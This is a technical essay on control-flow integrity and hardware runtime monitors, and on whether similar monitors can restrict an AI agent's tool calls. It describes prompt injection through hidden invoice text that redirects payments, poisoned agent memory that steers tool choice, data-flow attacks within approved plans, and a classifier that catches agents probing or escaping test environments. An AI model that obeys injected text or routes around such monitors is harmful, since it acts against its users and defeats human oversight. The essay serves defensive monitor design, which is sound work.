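# Control-flow integrity as a model for hardware monitors of an AI agent's actions

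## What control-flow integrity checks in an ordinary program

Control-flow integrity (CFI) defends a program against attackers who try to make it run its own code in an order that its programmers never intended. It relies on a control-flow graph, made before the program starts, that maps the program's blocks of code and has an edge wherever execution may pass from one block to another. While the program runs, a check compares its jumps with the graph and stops the program before any jump that the graph doesn't allow. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues defined the technique and built the first implementation in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). Burow, Zhang and Payer report in *SoK*, a later survey of defences for return addresses, that Google uses CFI in Chrome and Android and that Microsoft uses it in Windows 10 and Edge.

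The check can be done without knowing what the program is for, and it is simple enough for a small circuit. These two properties make CFI a candidate model for monitoring the actions of an AI agent. An AI agent is a trained model, usually a language model, that ordinary software runs in a loop and whose outputs have effects in the world, such as sending an email, deleting a file or moving a robot arm. Each such output is an action. A monitor is a component, separate from the model and not itself trained, that inspects each action before it takes effect and can block it. How much a monitor can borrow from CFI depends on what CFI checks and what kind of attacker it can withstand.

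### How a function finds its way back

A program in memory is a row of instructions, each with a numbered address. The processor keeps the address of the current instruction in a register (a small store inside the processor) called the program counter. The processor normally moves on to the next instruction. Programmers group instructions into functions, such as one that sorts a list, so that many parts of a program can use the same code. A program calls a function by jumping to its first instruction.

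When the function ends, execution has to return to the place the call came from, which can differ from call to call. So before the jump, the processor saves the address of the instruction after the call, known as the return address. It goes on top of the stack, an area of memory where running functions also keep their temporary data. The function's last instruction removes the address from the stack and loads it into the program counter. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016), a survey that shares its main title with the 2005 paper, explains that without a stored address, a function would have to list all its possible callers and work out by comparison which one to return to.

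The return address is vulnerable because the stack is ordinary writable memory. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to make sure that incoming data fits the space reserved for it. Suppose a function reserves 16 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives over the network. If 40 bytes arrive and the programmer forgot to check the length, the function overwrites whatever lies beyond the reserved space, which may include the return address. If it does, the program counter receives a number that the sender chose when the function finishes.

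An attacker who can do this does not need to supply any code. Many processors can block the execution of data, which prevents the older attack of sending instructions in the message and jumping to them. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming. They fill the stack with a series of addresses, each pointing to a few instructions that are already in the program or its libraries and end in a return. Each fragment performs a small step, and its return jumps to the next address. In an example from Burow and colleagues, one fragment loads a short piece of text and the next return enters a library function that opens a command shell.

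### The policy and the label check

Under the policy of Abadi and colleagues, execution "must follow a path of a Control-Flow Graph" determined ahead of time. Most jumps need only one check, before the program starts, because the instruction itself contains the destination and nobody can change the instruction. Computed jumps are harder to check because they take their destination from a register or from memory when they execute. They include returns and calls through a function pointer, a variable that holds a function's address and lets the program choose which function to call while it runs.

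For these cases, the 2005 implementation rewrites the machine code to insert a label at every legitimate destination. The label is a 32-bit pattern inside an instruction that has no other effect. Before each computed jump, the implementation also inserts a few instructions that read the bits at the intended destination and compare them with the label that jump is allowed to reach. The jump goes ahead if they match, and otherwise the program stops at once.

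The inserted code also first copies the destination from memory into a register, then checks that copy and jumps to it. If it checked the value in memory and then read it from memory again for the jump, an attacker could change the value between the two reads. Any monitor that inspects one copy of a request while the system executes another has the same vulnerability.

Each label stands for a group of destinations, and two destinations share a label when the graph has edges to both from the same set of jumps. This keeps the check down to one comparison, but it can allow jumps that the graph forbids. If one jump may reach only destination *m*, and another may reach *m* or *n*, a simple implementation gives *m* and *n* the same label, so the first jump can also reach *n*. An implementation can fix this by duplicating some code until the groups no longer overlap, or by placing more than one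 label at a destination. Abadi and colleagues thought that even a very coarse version, with one label for the starts of functions and another for the places where returns may land, would give significant protection, because it rules out jumps into the middle of a function. Their implementation slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 16% on average and by 45% in the worst case.

In the later literature, a forward edge is a jump or call into a piece of code, and a backward edge is a return from a function to the code that called it. A loop that jumps back to its own beginning still follows a forward edge, because the terms don't refer to positions in memory. The program determines which functions a given call may reach, so they can be listed in advance, but where a return should go depends on which call is in progress.

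### The attacker and the guarantee

Abadi and colleagues assume a strong attacker who fully controls the program's data memory and can read or overwrite anything in it, including the stack, at any time. They concede that this may look pessimistic, but defend it because the model is clear enough to reason about formally and because real memory errors do sometimes allow arbitrary changes. The model also covers an attacker who already controls another part of the same program. The guarantee rests on four assumptions about what the attacker cannot reach.

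| Assumption | What an attacker could do if it failed |
|---|---|
| The label patterns occur nowhere else in the code | Jump to an unintended place that happens to contain the right bits |
| The program cannot modify its own code while it runs | Overwrite the check |
| The processor does not execute data as code | Write new code into data memory, put the expected label in front of it and jump there |
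| Nobody can tamper with the registers that the check uses | Change the destination after the comparison |

The second and third are a problem for programs that generate or load new code while running. Abadi and colleagues thought most software was static enough that this didn't matter much, but they were working on an extension for the exceptions.

The proof is in a companion paper. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, describe the state of a machine by four things: its code memory, its data memory, its registers and its program counter, written *pc*. The machine can take two kinds of step. A normal step carries out the instruction at *pc*. An attack step replaces the whole of data memory, and all but three reserved registers, with anything the attacker likes, but leaves the code and *pc* alone. The program must first pass an inspection, which confirms among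 other things that the full checking sequence precedes every computed jump, that labels stand only at legitimate destinations, and that no other jump lands partway through a check. For a program that passes and starts at address 0, take any run through states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, with normal and attack steps mixed in any order. Then for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, at least one of the following holds:

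- the step from Sᵢ to Sᵢ₊₁ is an attack step, and *pc* does not change;
- the new *pc* belongs to succ(*pc*), the set of addresses that the graph allows after the old one.

The proof is by induction over the steps of the run. It shows that execution stays on the control-flow graph however often an attacker rewrites data memory, and that a library function that is unreachable in the graph never runs.

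The proof covers a simplified machine with ten kinds of instruction and without threads, virtual memory or dynamically loaded libraries. The authors did not extend it to the x86 processors on which their implementation ran, because they expected laborious work with diminishing returns. The result requires only the inspection, which is short and simple, to be correct. If a bug in the complicated tool that rewrites the program makes it leave out a check, the program fails the inspection. Someone building a monitor for a model too large to analyse would also want to rely only on a short, simple check.

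### One function, two callers

The main example in the 2005 paper is a function `sort2` that sorts two lists. It calls a second function, `sort`, first to sort list *a* in ascending order and then to sort list *b* in descending order. Each time it passes the address of a comparison function, "less than" or "greater than", which `sort` calls through a pointer. This indirect call is a forward edge. The graph permits either comparison function as its destination, so both have the same label, and a call to anything else stops the program.

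The check loses precision on the backward edge. `sort` may return to either of two places in `sort2`, the instruction after the first call (site 1) or the instruction after the second (site 2). The graph has an edge from the end of `sort` to each, so both carry the label 55, and the check at the end of `sort` tests for 55.

Suppose an attacker changes the return address from site 1 to site 2 while `sort` is sorting list *a*. The label matches, so the check passes. `sort2` continues as though both calls had finished, and list *b* stays unsorted. The attacker could also change the second call's return address to site 1, which makes the program sort *b* again, and could repeat the change to keep the program in a loop. Skipping a sort does little harm, but in a program that calls one function twice to check a user's permission for two files, returning from the first call to site 2 would skip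 the second check.

Other ways of storing a precomputed set of return sites have the same result. *BackFlow*, by Bresch, Lysecky and Hély, presents a compiler-based tool that protects returns on small ARM microcontrollers, the chips inside many embedded devices. The tool relies on a bitmap, a row of bits "where each set bit indicates a valid pointer destination". With this protection, programs on their test board took between 1.5 and 4.5% longer to run. But site 1 and site 2 are both valid destinations, so both bits are set, and the bitmap doesn't record which call is still open. A finer analysis of the program would not help, because both returns occur in a correct run, at different moments.

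A shadow stack supplies the missing information by keeping a protected second copy of the return addresses. Each call puts the return address on both stacks, and each return takes the top entry off both and compares them. Since the most recent call is always on top, this also works for deeply nested calls. The two methods compare as follows for `sort2`.

| Moment | Address on the ordinary stack | Precomputed set | Shadow stack |
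|---|---|---|---|
| End of first call | Site 1 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| End of first call | Site 2 (attacker's change) | Accepts | Refuses |
| End of second call | Site 1 (attacker's change) | Accepts | Refuses |
| End of either call | Middle of another function | Refuses | Refuses |

Burow and colleagues consider the precomputed set too imprecise to prevent attacks on returns in general, and they recommend using a shadow stack alongside CFI on the forward edges.

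A shadow stack is more precise than labels but harder to protect. Labels sit in read-only code, whereas a shadow stack changes with every call, so it needs memory that the program's calls and returns can update but the attacker cannot. Abadi and colleagues put theirs in a separate memory segment and used CFI to ensure that only the inserted call and return sequences could access it. CFI and the shadow stack together slowed programs by 21% on average. Hardware shadow stacks now exist for x86, 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, although they are off by default when a program starts, according to proposed Linux kernel documentation posted to a Linaro mailing list (2025). On RISC-V, an ordinary instruction that tries to write to the shadow stack causes a fault, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow stack to protect function returns on RISC-V Linux*.

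A second difficulty is that calls and returns do not always pair up in correct programs. C and C++ both have ways to abandon several unfinished functions at once, for example after an error. A shadow stack that keeps its own pointer to the top entry then has to work out how many entries to discard, or it will stop a correct program. An error is called a false refusal when a check blocks a legitimate action or run, and a missed violation when it allows an illegitimate one. The precomputed set produces missed violations in the second and third rows of the table.

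A protected record can support stricter rules than matching returns. Abadi and colleagues mention a rule under which function *g* may call function *h* only if function *f* has just called *g*, and another under which *f* may run at most as often as *g*. The second rule requires a count, so a list of single permitted steps cannot express it.

### Where the graph comes from

The theorem holds for any graph the defender supplies that meets certain conditions on its form. If the graph permits too many paths, the proof is still valid but the protection is poor. Abadi and colleagues name three possible sources for the graph: analysis of the program's source code or machine code, profiling (recording which paths the program takes in trial runs), and an explicit written policy.

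"Control-Flow Integrity" builds its graph by analysis and errs toward allowing too much. A computed call may go to any function whose address the program uses anywhere as a value. The graph therefore includes edges that no correct run would follow, and an attacker could use any of them. But if the analysis has missed nothing, the check never stops a correct run. Profiling tends to allow too little, because a graph made from trial runs contains only what happened in those runs. A rare but legitimate path may be missing, and the check will then refuse it. The quality of a written policy depends on how well its author anticipated the program's behavior.

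Each source has a rough counterpart for an AI agent. A defender can derive the permitted actions from the user's request, learn them from records of earlier runs, or write rules by hand. The first is the weakest match, because a program's code contains every path the program can take, which is why analysis can guarantee that the check won't interrupt a correct run. A request to book a flight doesn't contain every path the agent can take, and no one can read those paths from the model's weights.

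Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect graph, CFI does not prevent attacks that stay within the permitted paths. They manually reviewed a number of well-known exploits and concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda, a computer worm, and some similar attacks. In those attacks, misleading text, such as a web address, caused a program to launch a dangerous tool along a path the graph already allowed.

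That exception resembles prompt injection, the main threat to AI agents. An attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that an agent reads, and the text makes the agent act against its user's wishes. Like the overlong name in the earlier example, the text arrives as data through an ordinary channel and causes behaviour that nobody on the receiving side intended. A monitor's input is the action stream, the ordered sequence of actions that the agent emits during a task. Can a list of permitted actions and sequences, fixed in advance and enforced outside the model, restrict that stream as a control-flow graph restricts a program?

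## Building a hardware monitor for a program's control flow

Abadi and colleagues put their checks into the program as extra instructions. A separate circuit beside the processor can make the same checks, and an attacker who controls the program's memory cannot reach it there. *Secure Embedded Processing through Hardware-assisted Run-time Monitoring* (Arora, Ravi and colleagues, 2005) describes such a circuit for the small processors in embedded devices. The circuit attaches to an existing processor without changes to the processor. Its rules come from an analysis of the program during compilation, so nobody has to write a security policy by hand.

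### From a call graph to a state machine

While a compiler translates a program, it can record which functions each function calls. This record is a call graph, which is coarser than a control-flow graph because it leaves out the jumps inside each function. Where the code calls a function through a pointer, the graph has an edge to every function whose address the pointer could hold.

The monitor stores the call graph as a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. A program of *N* functions needs *N* + 1 states, one for each function and one named INVALID. Each edge from function *i* to function *j* becomes two transitions. A call to *j* moves the machine from state *i* to state *j*, and a return to *i* moves it from state *j* back to state *i*. Every other call or return leads to INVALID.

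Arora and colleagues take their example of an attack from SoX, a program that converts audio files. Its function `st_wavstartread` reserves 256 bytes for text, calls `findChunk` to get a length from the file's header, and calls `st_reads` to copy that many bytes from the file. Nothing checks that the length is 256 or less. The state machine below is for a version cut down to four functions, in which `main` calls `st_wavstartread` directly.

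| State | Permitted calls | Permitted returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1: `main` | To 2 | None |
| 2: `st_wavstartread` | To 3 or 4 | To 1 |
| 3: `findChunk` | None | To 2 |
| 4: `st_reads` | None | To 2 |
| 5: INVALID | None | None |

Two more tables translate memory addresses into function numbers. The start table is fixed and holds the address of each function's first instruction. The return table holds the address where execution should resume after each call in progress, and the monitor updates it as the program runs. The compiler's tools attach the fixed data to the program file, and the loader, the software that starts programs, copies it into the monitor's memory before the program's first instruction runs.

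### One call and two returns

The processor sends the monitor each instruction as it completes, together with the instruction's address from the program counter. Suppose that `main` has called `st_wavstartread` and should resume at address 124. The machine is in state 2, and the return table records that 124 belongs to function 1. (The addresses here are invented.)

At address 220, `st_wavstartread` calls `st_reads`, which begins at address 400. The monitor finds 400 in the start table and gets function number 4. State 2 permits a call to function 4, so the machine moves to state 4. The monitor also records in the return table that address 224, which holds the instruction after the call, belongs to function 2.

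When `st_reads` has copied its data, it returns to 224. The return table gives function number 2, and state 4 permits a return to 2. The machine goes back to state 2 and the program continues.

But the file's header gives a length far above 256, so the copied data runs past the reserved space and changes the return address of `st_wavstartread` from 124 to 900, where the attacker's instructions are. When `st_wavstartread` returns, the monitor looks up 900 in the return table and finds no entry. It then raises a signal named `invalid`, which triggers a processor interrupt that software cannot disable. The device's designer decides what the interrupt does, such as ending the program or putting the processor into a secure mode.

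The state machine catches some returns that the return table would let through. If an attacker made `st_reads` return to 124, the table would have an entry, because the call from `main` is still in progress. But state 4 has no return to function 1, so the machine would go to INVALID.

The monitor has one other output, `stall`, which freezes the processor while the monitor finishes a check. A stall does not indicate a violation, and Arora and colleagues expected stalls to be very rare.

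Because the return table contains only calls in progress, it blocks most of the invalid returns that a shadow stack would block. It would refuse the early return to site 2 in `sort2`, since the second call to `sort` has not yet happened. The two differ when a function calls itself. If function B calls A, and A then calls itself a hundred times, the table keeps one entry for the place in B and one for the place in A, and does not count the calls. As Arora and colleagues describe the lookup, a return from the innermost A straight to B would match an entry and a permitted transition, although a shadow stack would refuse it.

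### What finer checks cost

The call graph does not help against an attacker who jumps over a password check inside a single function. To detect such jumps, Arora and colleagues added a table of basic blocks, which are stretches of code that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Each row gives a block's position in its function and the blocks that may follow it. At most two blocks can follow, depending on whether the branch at the end is taken, except where a computed jump needs a longer list.

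An attacker could also overwrite the instructions inside a block without changing its jumps. To detect this, the monitor can compute a cryptographic hash of each block as it runs and compare part of the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any instruction does, with a stored value.

The researchers estimated the circuit's area for eight benchmark programs, as a share of the area of an ARM920T processor core with its caches. The last column gives the estimates for the faster of two hash designs, which works on several blocks at once.

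| Program | Functions | Basic blocks | Call graph only | With basic blocks | With hashes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio decoder | 7 | 27 | 0.16% | 0.22% | 3.10% |
| Speech coder | 137 | 1,130 | 1.20% | 3.14% | 6.52% |
| Video encoder | 116 | 2,114 | 0.98% | 5.17% | 9.07% |
| Average of all eight | | | 0.72% | 2.44% | 5.59% |

The area grows with the size of the map. The speech coder has the most functions and the largest call-graph checker, at 1.20%. The video encoder has fewer functions but nearly twice as many blocks, and its block table brings the total for the two control-flow checks to 5.17%, the highest of the programs.

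### Detection and prevention

Arora and colleagues simulated two ways of running the control-flow checks. In detection mode, the processor keeps running while the monitor checks a jump, and stalls only if it completes another jump before the check finishes. In prevention mode, no later instruction can complete until the monitor has approved the jump.

With the monitor's tables on the processor chip, either mode slowed programs by less than 1%. With the tables in separate memory, a lookup took 40 nanoseconds, or four cycles of the simulated processor, and checking inside functions slowed programs by an average of 1.77% in detection mode and 4.94% in prevention mode. Prevention mode is slower because the processor waits after every jump, while in detection mode it spends most of that time running ordinary instructions.

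In detection mode, the attacker's instructions can run before the monitor flags them. A single instruction may be enough to do harm, because in many small devices the program operates a motor or lock by writing a number to that part's memory address.

In *DExIE*, Spang, Lavan and colleagues built a hardware monitor for devices such as a smart door lock or a medical radiation machine. The usual interfaces for tracing a processor report instructions only after they complete, which is too late to stop them, so DExIE reads from an earlier stage of execution. It has one state machine per function, plus a shadow stack. At each jump, it compares the address the processor is about to use with the permitted ones, and resets the processor if none matches. DExIE reaches a decision in one or two clock cycles, and stalls the processor where necessary so that the decision always comes before an illegal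 instruction can write to memory.

Enforcing this guarantee slowed some processors. The researchers attached DExIE to four small RISC-V cores (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions) on reconfigurable chips. One core ran as fast as before. Another, designed for very high clock speeds, fell from 340 to 145 MHz, and its programs took more than twice as long. DExIE also increased the amount of logic by 54% to 124%. These percentages are much higher than those of Arora and colleagues, partly because a monitor of the same size adds proportionally more to a tiny core.

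### A checker on a second processor

A circuit built for one kind of check is hard to change later. *TitanCFI* (Parisi, Musa and colleagues, 2024) moved the check into software on a second processor that the chip already had. That processor is part of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. A root of trust is a protected unit, with its own processor and private memory, that stores keys and verifies software at start-up. It usually has little to do after that.

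In this design, the main processor identifies each call, return and computed jump as it completes. It then queues a 224-bit record containing the instruction, its address, the address that follows it and the destination. A program on OpenTitan takes one record at a time, applies a shadow-stack rule and sends back a result. A violation causes an exception, which interrupts the monitored program. The main processor stalls when the queue is full or, rarely, when it completes two of these instructions in the same cycle. The design detects violations but doesn't prevent them, because a jump has already completed when its record enters the queue.

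The additions took up less than 1% of the chip's resources, but each check was slow, averaging 267 cycles in the basic version. About 60% of that time went to waking OpenTitan and handling the interrupt. When OpenTitan stayed awake and continuously polled for new records, the average fell to 112 cycles. The researchers estimated that also giving OpenTitan faster memory access would reduce it to 73.

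Most benchmark programs lost less than 10% of their performance, at least with the fastest version, but a few became many times slower. A matrix-multiplication program made a call, return or computed jump about every six cycles. It took about 12 times as long with a 73-cycle check and about 44 times as long with a 267-cycle check. A checksum program made only 15 of these transfers in 3.5 million cycles and had no measurable slowdown. Parisi and colleagues point out that the worst cases were mostly numerical programs, which they would not expect anyone to protect in practice. For any monitor of this kind, the slowdown depends on how long a check takes compared with the time between events.

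A slow checker can still prevent harm outside the device if the device's outputs are held until the check. In *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026) describe a design with a buffer between the processor and the outside world. The buffer keeps each output for a limited time and releases it only if the monitor reports no anomaly. A hijacked program may therefore run for a while, but its output does not leave the device before the check. The team has implemented parts of the wider architecture but has not yet integrated them.

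### Checks built into the instruction set

The newest designs don't use a separate table for each program. RISC-V now has two standard extensions for CFI, and in *CVA6-CFI*, Manoni, Parisi and colleagues (2026) built and measured the first hardware for them. One extension adds a shadow stack, with instructions to store and check return addresses. The other adds landing pads, which are instructions that mark permitted destinations. After a computed jump, the processor raises an exception unless the next instruction is a landing pad with the expected label. This resembles the label check of Abadi and colleagues, except that the processor now does the comparison.

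The new units added 1.0% to the area of the core, not counting its caches, and did not reduce its clock speed. Programs ran up to 15.6% slower, mainly because the shadow stack needs extra memory accesses, whereas a landing pad takes a single cycle. The circuit can be this small because the compiler spreads the rules through the program's own code. Every program therefore has to be recompiled, and the test programs grew by 7.6 to 9.2%.

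Intel and Arm processors have similar features. Intel's shadow stack works automatically with ordinary call and return instructions. For forward edges, Intel has only one kind of marker, so a computed call may reach any marked function. Arm's comparable marker has three variants. Arm processors can also protect a return address by adding a code computed with a secret key, which the processor checks before returning. None of these chips stores a map of which function may call which.

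Programs do not always use the protection that hardware supports. Intel processors have had shadow stacks since the 11th generation and AMD processors since Zen 3, according to *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026), a proposal for the Linux distribution Fedora. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Windows 11 can protect both applications and the kernel, the core of the operating system, but Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* lists the kernel protection as off by default. Linux 7.0 gained support for the RISC-V extensions in February 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/arch/riscv/kernel/usercfi.c*. In October 2025, Brown wrote in *Re: Concerns about SFrame viability for userspace stack walking* that Debian was only starting to build its packages with shadow-stack support and that a release was about two years away.

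Compatibility is the main obstacle. Under Fedora's proposal, a process gets a shadow stack only if the program and every library it loads at startup are marked as supporting it, so one unmarked library turns the protection off. If a protected program later tries to load an unmarked library, the load fails. Chrome and Firefox are not yet compatible, partly because they generate code while running. Fedora's steering committee approved the change in July 2026 but moved it from version 45 to version 46. The decision, recorded in Fedora's *Change* (2026), requires compatibility with Nvidia software and Python packages first.

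Software CFI has had similar problems. *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) examined 33 Android system images and found that fewer than 17% of the programs and libraries in recent ones had CFI protection. Every program depended on at least one unprotected library. On Windows, only 2.63% of the files examined had no protection, but Windows uses a coarse check. Even a finer check stops only some attacks. In tests reported in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025), the forward-edge checks of a widely used compiler blocked exploits for two of four real vulnerabilities.

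### Conditions that keep the circuit small

Arora and colleagues chose what to monitor by asking whether an attack would be likely to disturb it, whether software could extract it from a program automatically, and whether it was compact and cheap to check. Together with the later designs, their criteria suggest four conditions for a small and reliable monitor:

- The set of possible events is finite and known in advance.
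- Software can derive the table of permitted transitions automatically.
- The monitored program cannot hide or falsify an event.
- A violation is a definite mismatch that needs no interpretation.

A finite set of events lets the designer fix the size of the monitor's memory. In its tests, DExIE had room for 29 state machines, the largest with 512 states. A program with more or larger functions would need a different configuration or more memory.

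Automatic derivation is incomplete even for ordinary programs. Spang and colleagues' tool reads the finished machine code but cannot always determine where a computed jump may go. A programmer must then add a note to the code or build the table from recorded runs. The tool also does not support a common optimisation in which one function jumps directly into another instead of calling it. DExIE would make a false refusal here, treating the jump as an attack and resetting the processor. Spang and colleagues avoid this by turning the optimisation off in the compiler, which works because compiler settings control what kinds of jump a program contains.

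A monitor needs events that the program cannot hide, which is a reason to take them from the processor. Sachenbacher and colleagues give the example of a login service that should open a session only after checking a password and a second proof of identity. An attacker gets the service to run injected code and then alters the records that the monitoring software collects. The software still detects an anomaly, but the altered records make the anomaly look like routine maintenance. A hardware monitor reads a trace of the jumps that the processor actually made, which shows the injected code.

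When a violation is definite, the response can be automatic and severe. On Windows, a mismatch in the kernel's shadow stack halts the machine with a blue error screen. This makes false refusals very disruptive, and some legitimate drivers would cause them because they rewrite return addresses, for instance to make their code harder to copy. Microsoft therefore keeps a list of incompatible drivers and stops them from loading while the protection is on.

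Halting everything can be dangerous. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2025) describes a syringe pump in which an attacker has hijacked the networking task. A full reset would also interrupt the motor that delivers the drug and the sensors that monitor the patient, but only logging the violation would leave the hijacked task running. The paper's hardware, PAIR, ends only the task that broke the rule and blocks it until a trusted software update, while the other tasks continue. Each task's code has its own range of addresses, so PAIR identifies the task to end from the program counter. PAIR adds 2.3% to memory and hardware use.

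## Deciding what counts as an action when the model has no control-flow graph

The monitors described so far take their events from the processor, so it is easy to define an event as a call, a return or a jump. An AI agent's software also runs on a processor, and its owner could protect it with CFI. This would stop an attacker who exploits a memory error in the software, but not an agent that decides to pay the wrong person.

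### Why CFI does not constrain the model's decisions

An agent that pays a company's invoices might be able to read a file, get the bank balance, ask a person for approval, send money, send an email, or stop. A language model chooses among these six actions, and ordinary software called the harness runs the model in a loop. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) divides each turn of such a loop into a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action (the tool it names and the parameters), and an observation (what the tool returned).

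In each turn, the harness passes the text so far to the model, looks for a tool name in the reply, finds the function with that name, calls it and adds the result to the text. In the harness's control-flow graph, the call to the tool is a computed call, like the call from `sort` to a comparison function. The graph has an edge from this call to every tool, because each tool is the right destination for some reply.

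Suppose an invoice contains hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account at once. If the model complies, it writes "send money" where it would otherwise have written "get balance". The harness looks up that name and calls the function. Every jump follows an edge of the harness's control-flow graph and every return goes back to its caller, so neither the label check nor a shadow stack finds a violation. The computation inside the model gives no warning either, because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices in much the same order whatever text the model produces.

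The model's decision is therefore data, and CFI guarantees nothing about data. The theorem of Abadi and colleagues holds even if an attacker rewrites all of data memory at every step, so it would still hold if the attacker wrote the tool call directly. The harmful text can also arrive before the task it affects. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) showed that instructions stored in an agent's memory can change which tools it picks, and in what order, in later, harmless tasks.

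To restrict these decisions, a monitor needs a different graph, one that connects actions instead of blocks of code.

### Intended paths and habitual paths

A compiler can derive a program's control-flow graph from the source code because a programmer wrote the paths down. `sort2` sorts list *b* after list *a* because its author intended that order, and the source code stays the same when an attacker diverts a run. The graph includes paths that lead through the programmer's mistakes, but it is still independent of the run, so a check can compare the two.

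A model has no program text from which to derive a control-flow graph. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody writes down which action may follow which. Even if someone could work out every sequence of actions a model might produce, the result would include payments to attackers, since the model does produce those after reading certain text. The same numbers and the same computation produce both the hijacked runs and the legitimate ones. Deleting the rare sequences would not solve the problem, because how often a model does something doesn't determine whether it should.

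*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of unusual behaviour, one suspicious and one legitimate. An email agent could forward a message and then delete it, which may mean that an attacker is removing the traces of a theft. A bank customer might ask the bank's agent to read a lease and schedule the monthly payments it mentions. The developer may never have thought of that combination, but it fits the agent's purpose. A graph of the model's usual behaviour would treat both as rare. Sequeira and colleagues also build graphs from recorded runs, but they collect runs from normal use and from attacks separately, so the people who set up the runs judge which behaviour is acceptable.

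Developers usually cannot list every acceptable sequence of actions. As Sequeira and colleagues point out, an agent can combine its tools in any order, and neither its full range of functions nor its path through a given task is known beforehand. Even with only six actions, there are about 1.7 million possible eight-action sequences. Whoever builds the monitor has to get the permitted transitions from a source outside the model.

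### When the harness has a workflow

One objection is that many agents follow a workflow their developers wrote as ordinary code, rather than choosing freely from a list of tools. A program for paying invoices might ask the model to extract the supplier and amount. The program might then compare them with an order, ask a person for approval, and pay. The model fills in values at certain points, and the code determines what happens next.

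The comparison with CFI largely holds for such a system, because a programmer wrote down the intended order and a compiler can read it. Even ordinary CFI becomes useful, since the only edge into the payment function comes from the approval step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers this case by defining an agent's control flow as the selection and sequence of its tool calls. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines each tool call from the results so far. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. For example, an invoice could trigger the plan's "amount too high" branch, but no text in the invoice could create a branch that skips approval.

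The definition requires the plan to constrain the agent, but many workflows don't constrain it. If the workflow is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "always ask for approval before paying", the harness still has one call that can reach every tool. A workflow in code can have a similar gap if one stage gives the model all the tools and waits until it reports that it has finished. The graph shows that stage as a single node, but the model can call any tool within it.

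A strict workflow also rules out the lease request and any other useful task its author didn't foresee. Sequeira and colleagues argue that most agents serve a specific purpose and don't need unlimited functions. This is plausible for an agent that pays invoices, but less so for a general assistant or a coding agent, whose users expect it to handle unplanned requests. A plan also fixes only which tools the agent calls and when, so an attacker may still be able to change the data inside a valid plan, such as the account number in a payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this a data-flow attack.

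A separate monitor is most useful between these two extremes, where the model chooses the next action but someone can specify in advance which sequences of actions make sense.

### Where to observe the agent

A monitor can watch an agent's output at several stages. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of that text forms a tool call. The tool then makes operating-system calls, which are requests to open a file, send data or start a program. If the agent moves a machine, its output becomes motor commands.

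| Observation point | Set of events | What the monitor can tell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Finite but very large | Which piece of text comes next | A single token has no effect and little meaning |
| Tool calls | Short list chosen by the developer | Which kind of action the agent requests | Some tools can do almost anything |
| Operating-system calls | A few hundred kinds | Which files, programs and network addresses are involved | The purpose of the request is often invisible |
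| Motor commands | Ranges of numbers | What the machine is about to do | Almost any order can be legitimate |

Tokens are a poor choice for the unit of action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table of which tokens may follow which would need 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. The table also would not distinguish a payment from a sentence about a payment, since both can contain the same words.

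Tool calls have the advantage that people can understand them. An accountant can judge whether an agent should be allowed to send money straight after reading a file, but can't judge the order of tokens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a classifier that intervenes at the tool call in the company's own tests. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the classifier is a trained model, it may recognise an attempt that no table lists, but nobody can inspect it to find out in advance which attempts it will miss.

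Operating-system calls are harder for an agent to avoid than tool calls. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the script makes no tool calls, but it still needs the operating system to reach a disk or a network. The disadvantage is that operating-system calls show less about what the agent is doing. Checking a balance and sending money may both appear as encrypted messages to the same bank. A monitor at this level can stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but it cannot allow the balance check and refuse the payment.

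Motor commands are the closest to the physical effect. A robot arm may receive new target angles many times a second, and a table of which angle may follow which would be enormous or too coarse to help. Designers can instead limit the numbers, or group the movements into named actions such as "pick up" and "put down" and check those. Limiting the numbers has a long history outside AI in runtime-assurance systems, which place a trusted component between a controller that nobody has fully verified and the machine it controls.

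Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define the best position for a check as the execution boundary, the last point at which the system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. An earlier check can go wrong because a request changes as it becomes an action. "Pay this month's invoices" becomes a plan, then a tool call, and finally a transfer with a recipient and an amount. A person may have approved the plan before the amount was in it, or the account's state may have changed since. Wu and colleagues therefore require the decision to apply to the final version of the action, with every value filled in. The label check in CFI follows the same principle.

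For the invoice agent, these considerations favour placing the monitor between the harness and the tools, where it forwards exactly the call it has checked. *APPA* (2026) puts its checks in a similar place, at the gateways through which agents reach tool servers and command-line programs. This placement requires no change to the model. Operating-system restrictions can then block the routes that don't pass through a tool call.

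### Complete mediation

A rule about payments is useless if the agent can pay by a route that bypasses the monitor. Every effect must therefore pass through the monitor, a requirement called complete mediation. This is a classical requirement for a reference monitor, a component that enforces a security policy on every access to a system. A reference monitor must also resist tampering and be simple enough to verify.

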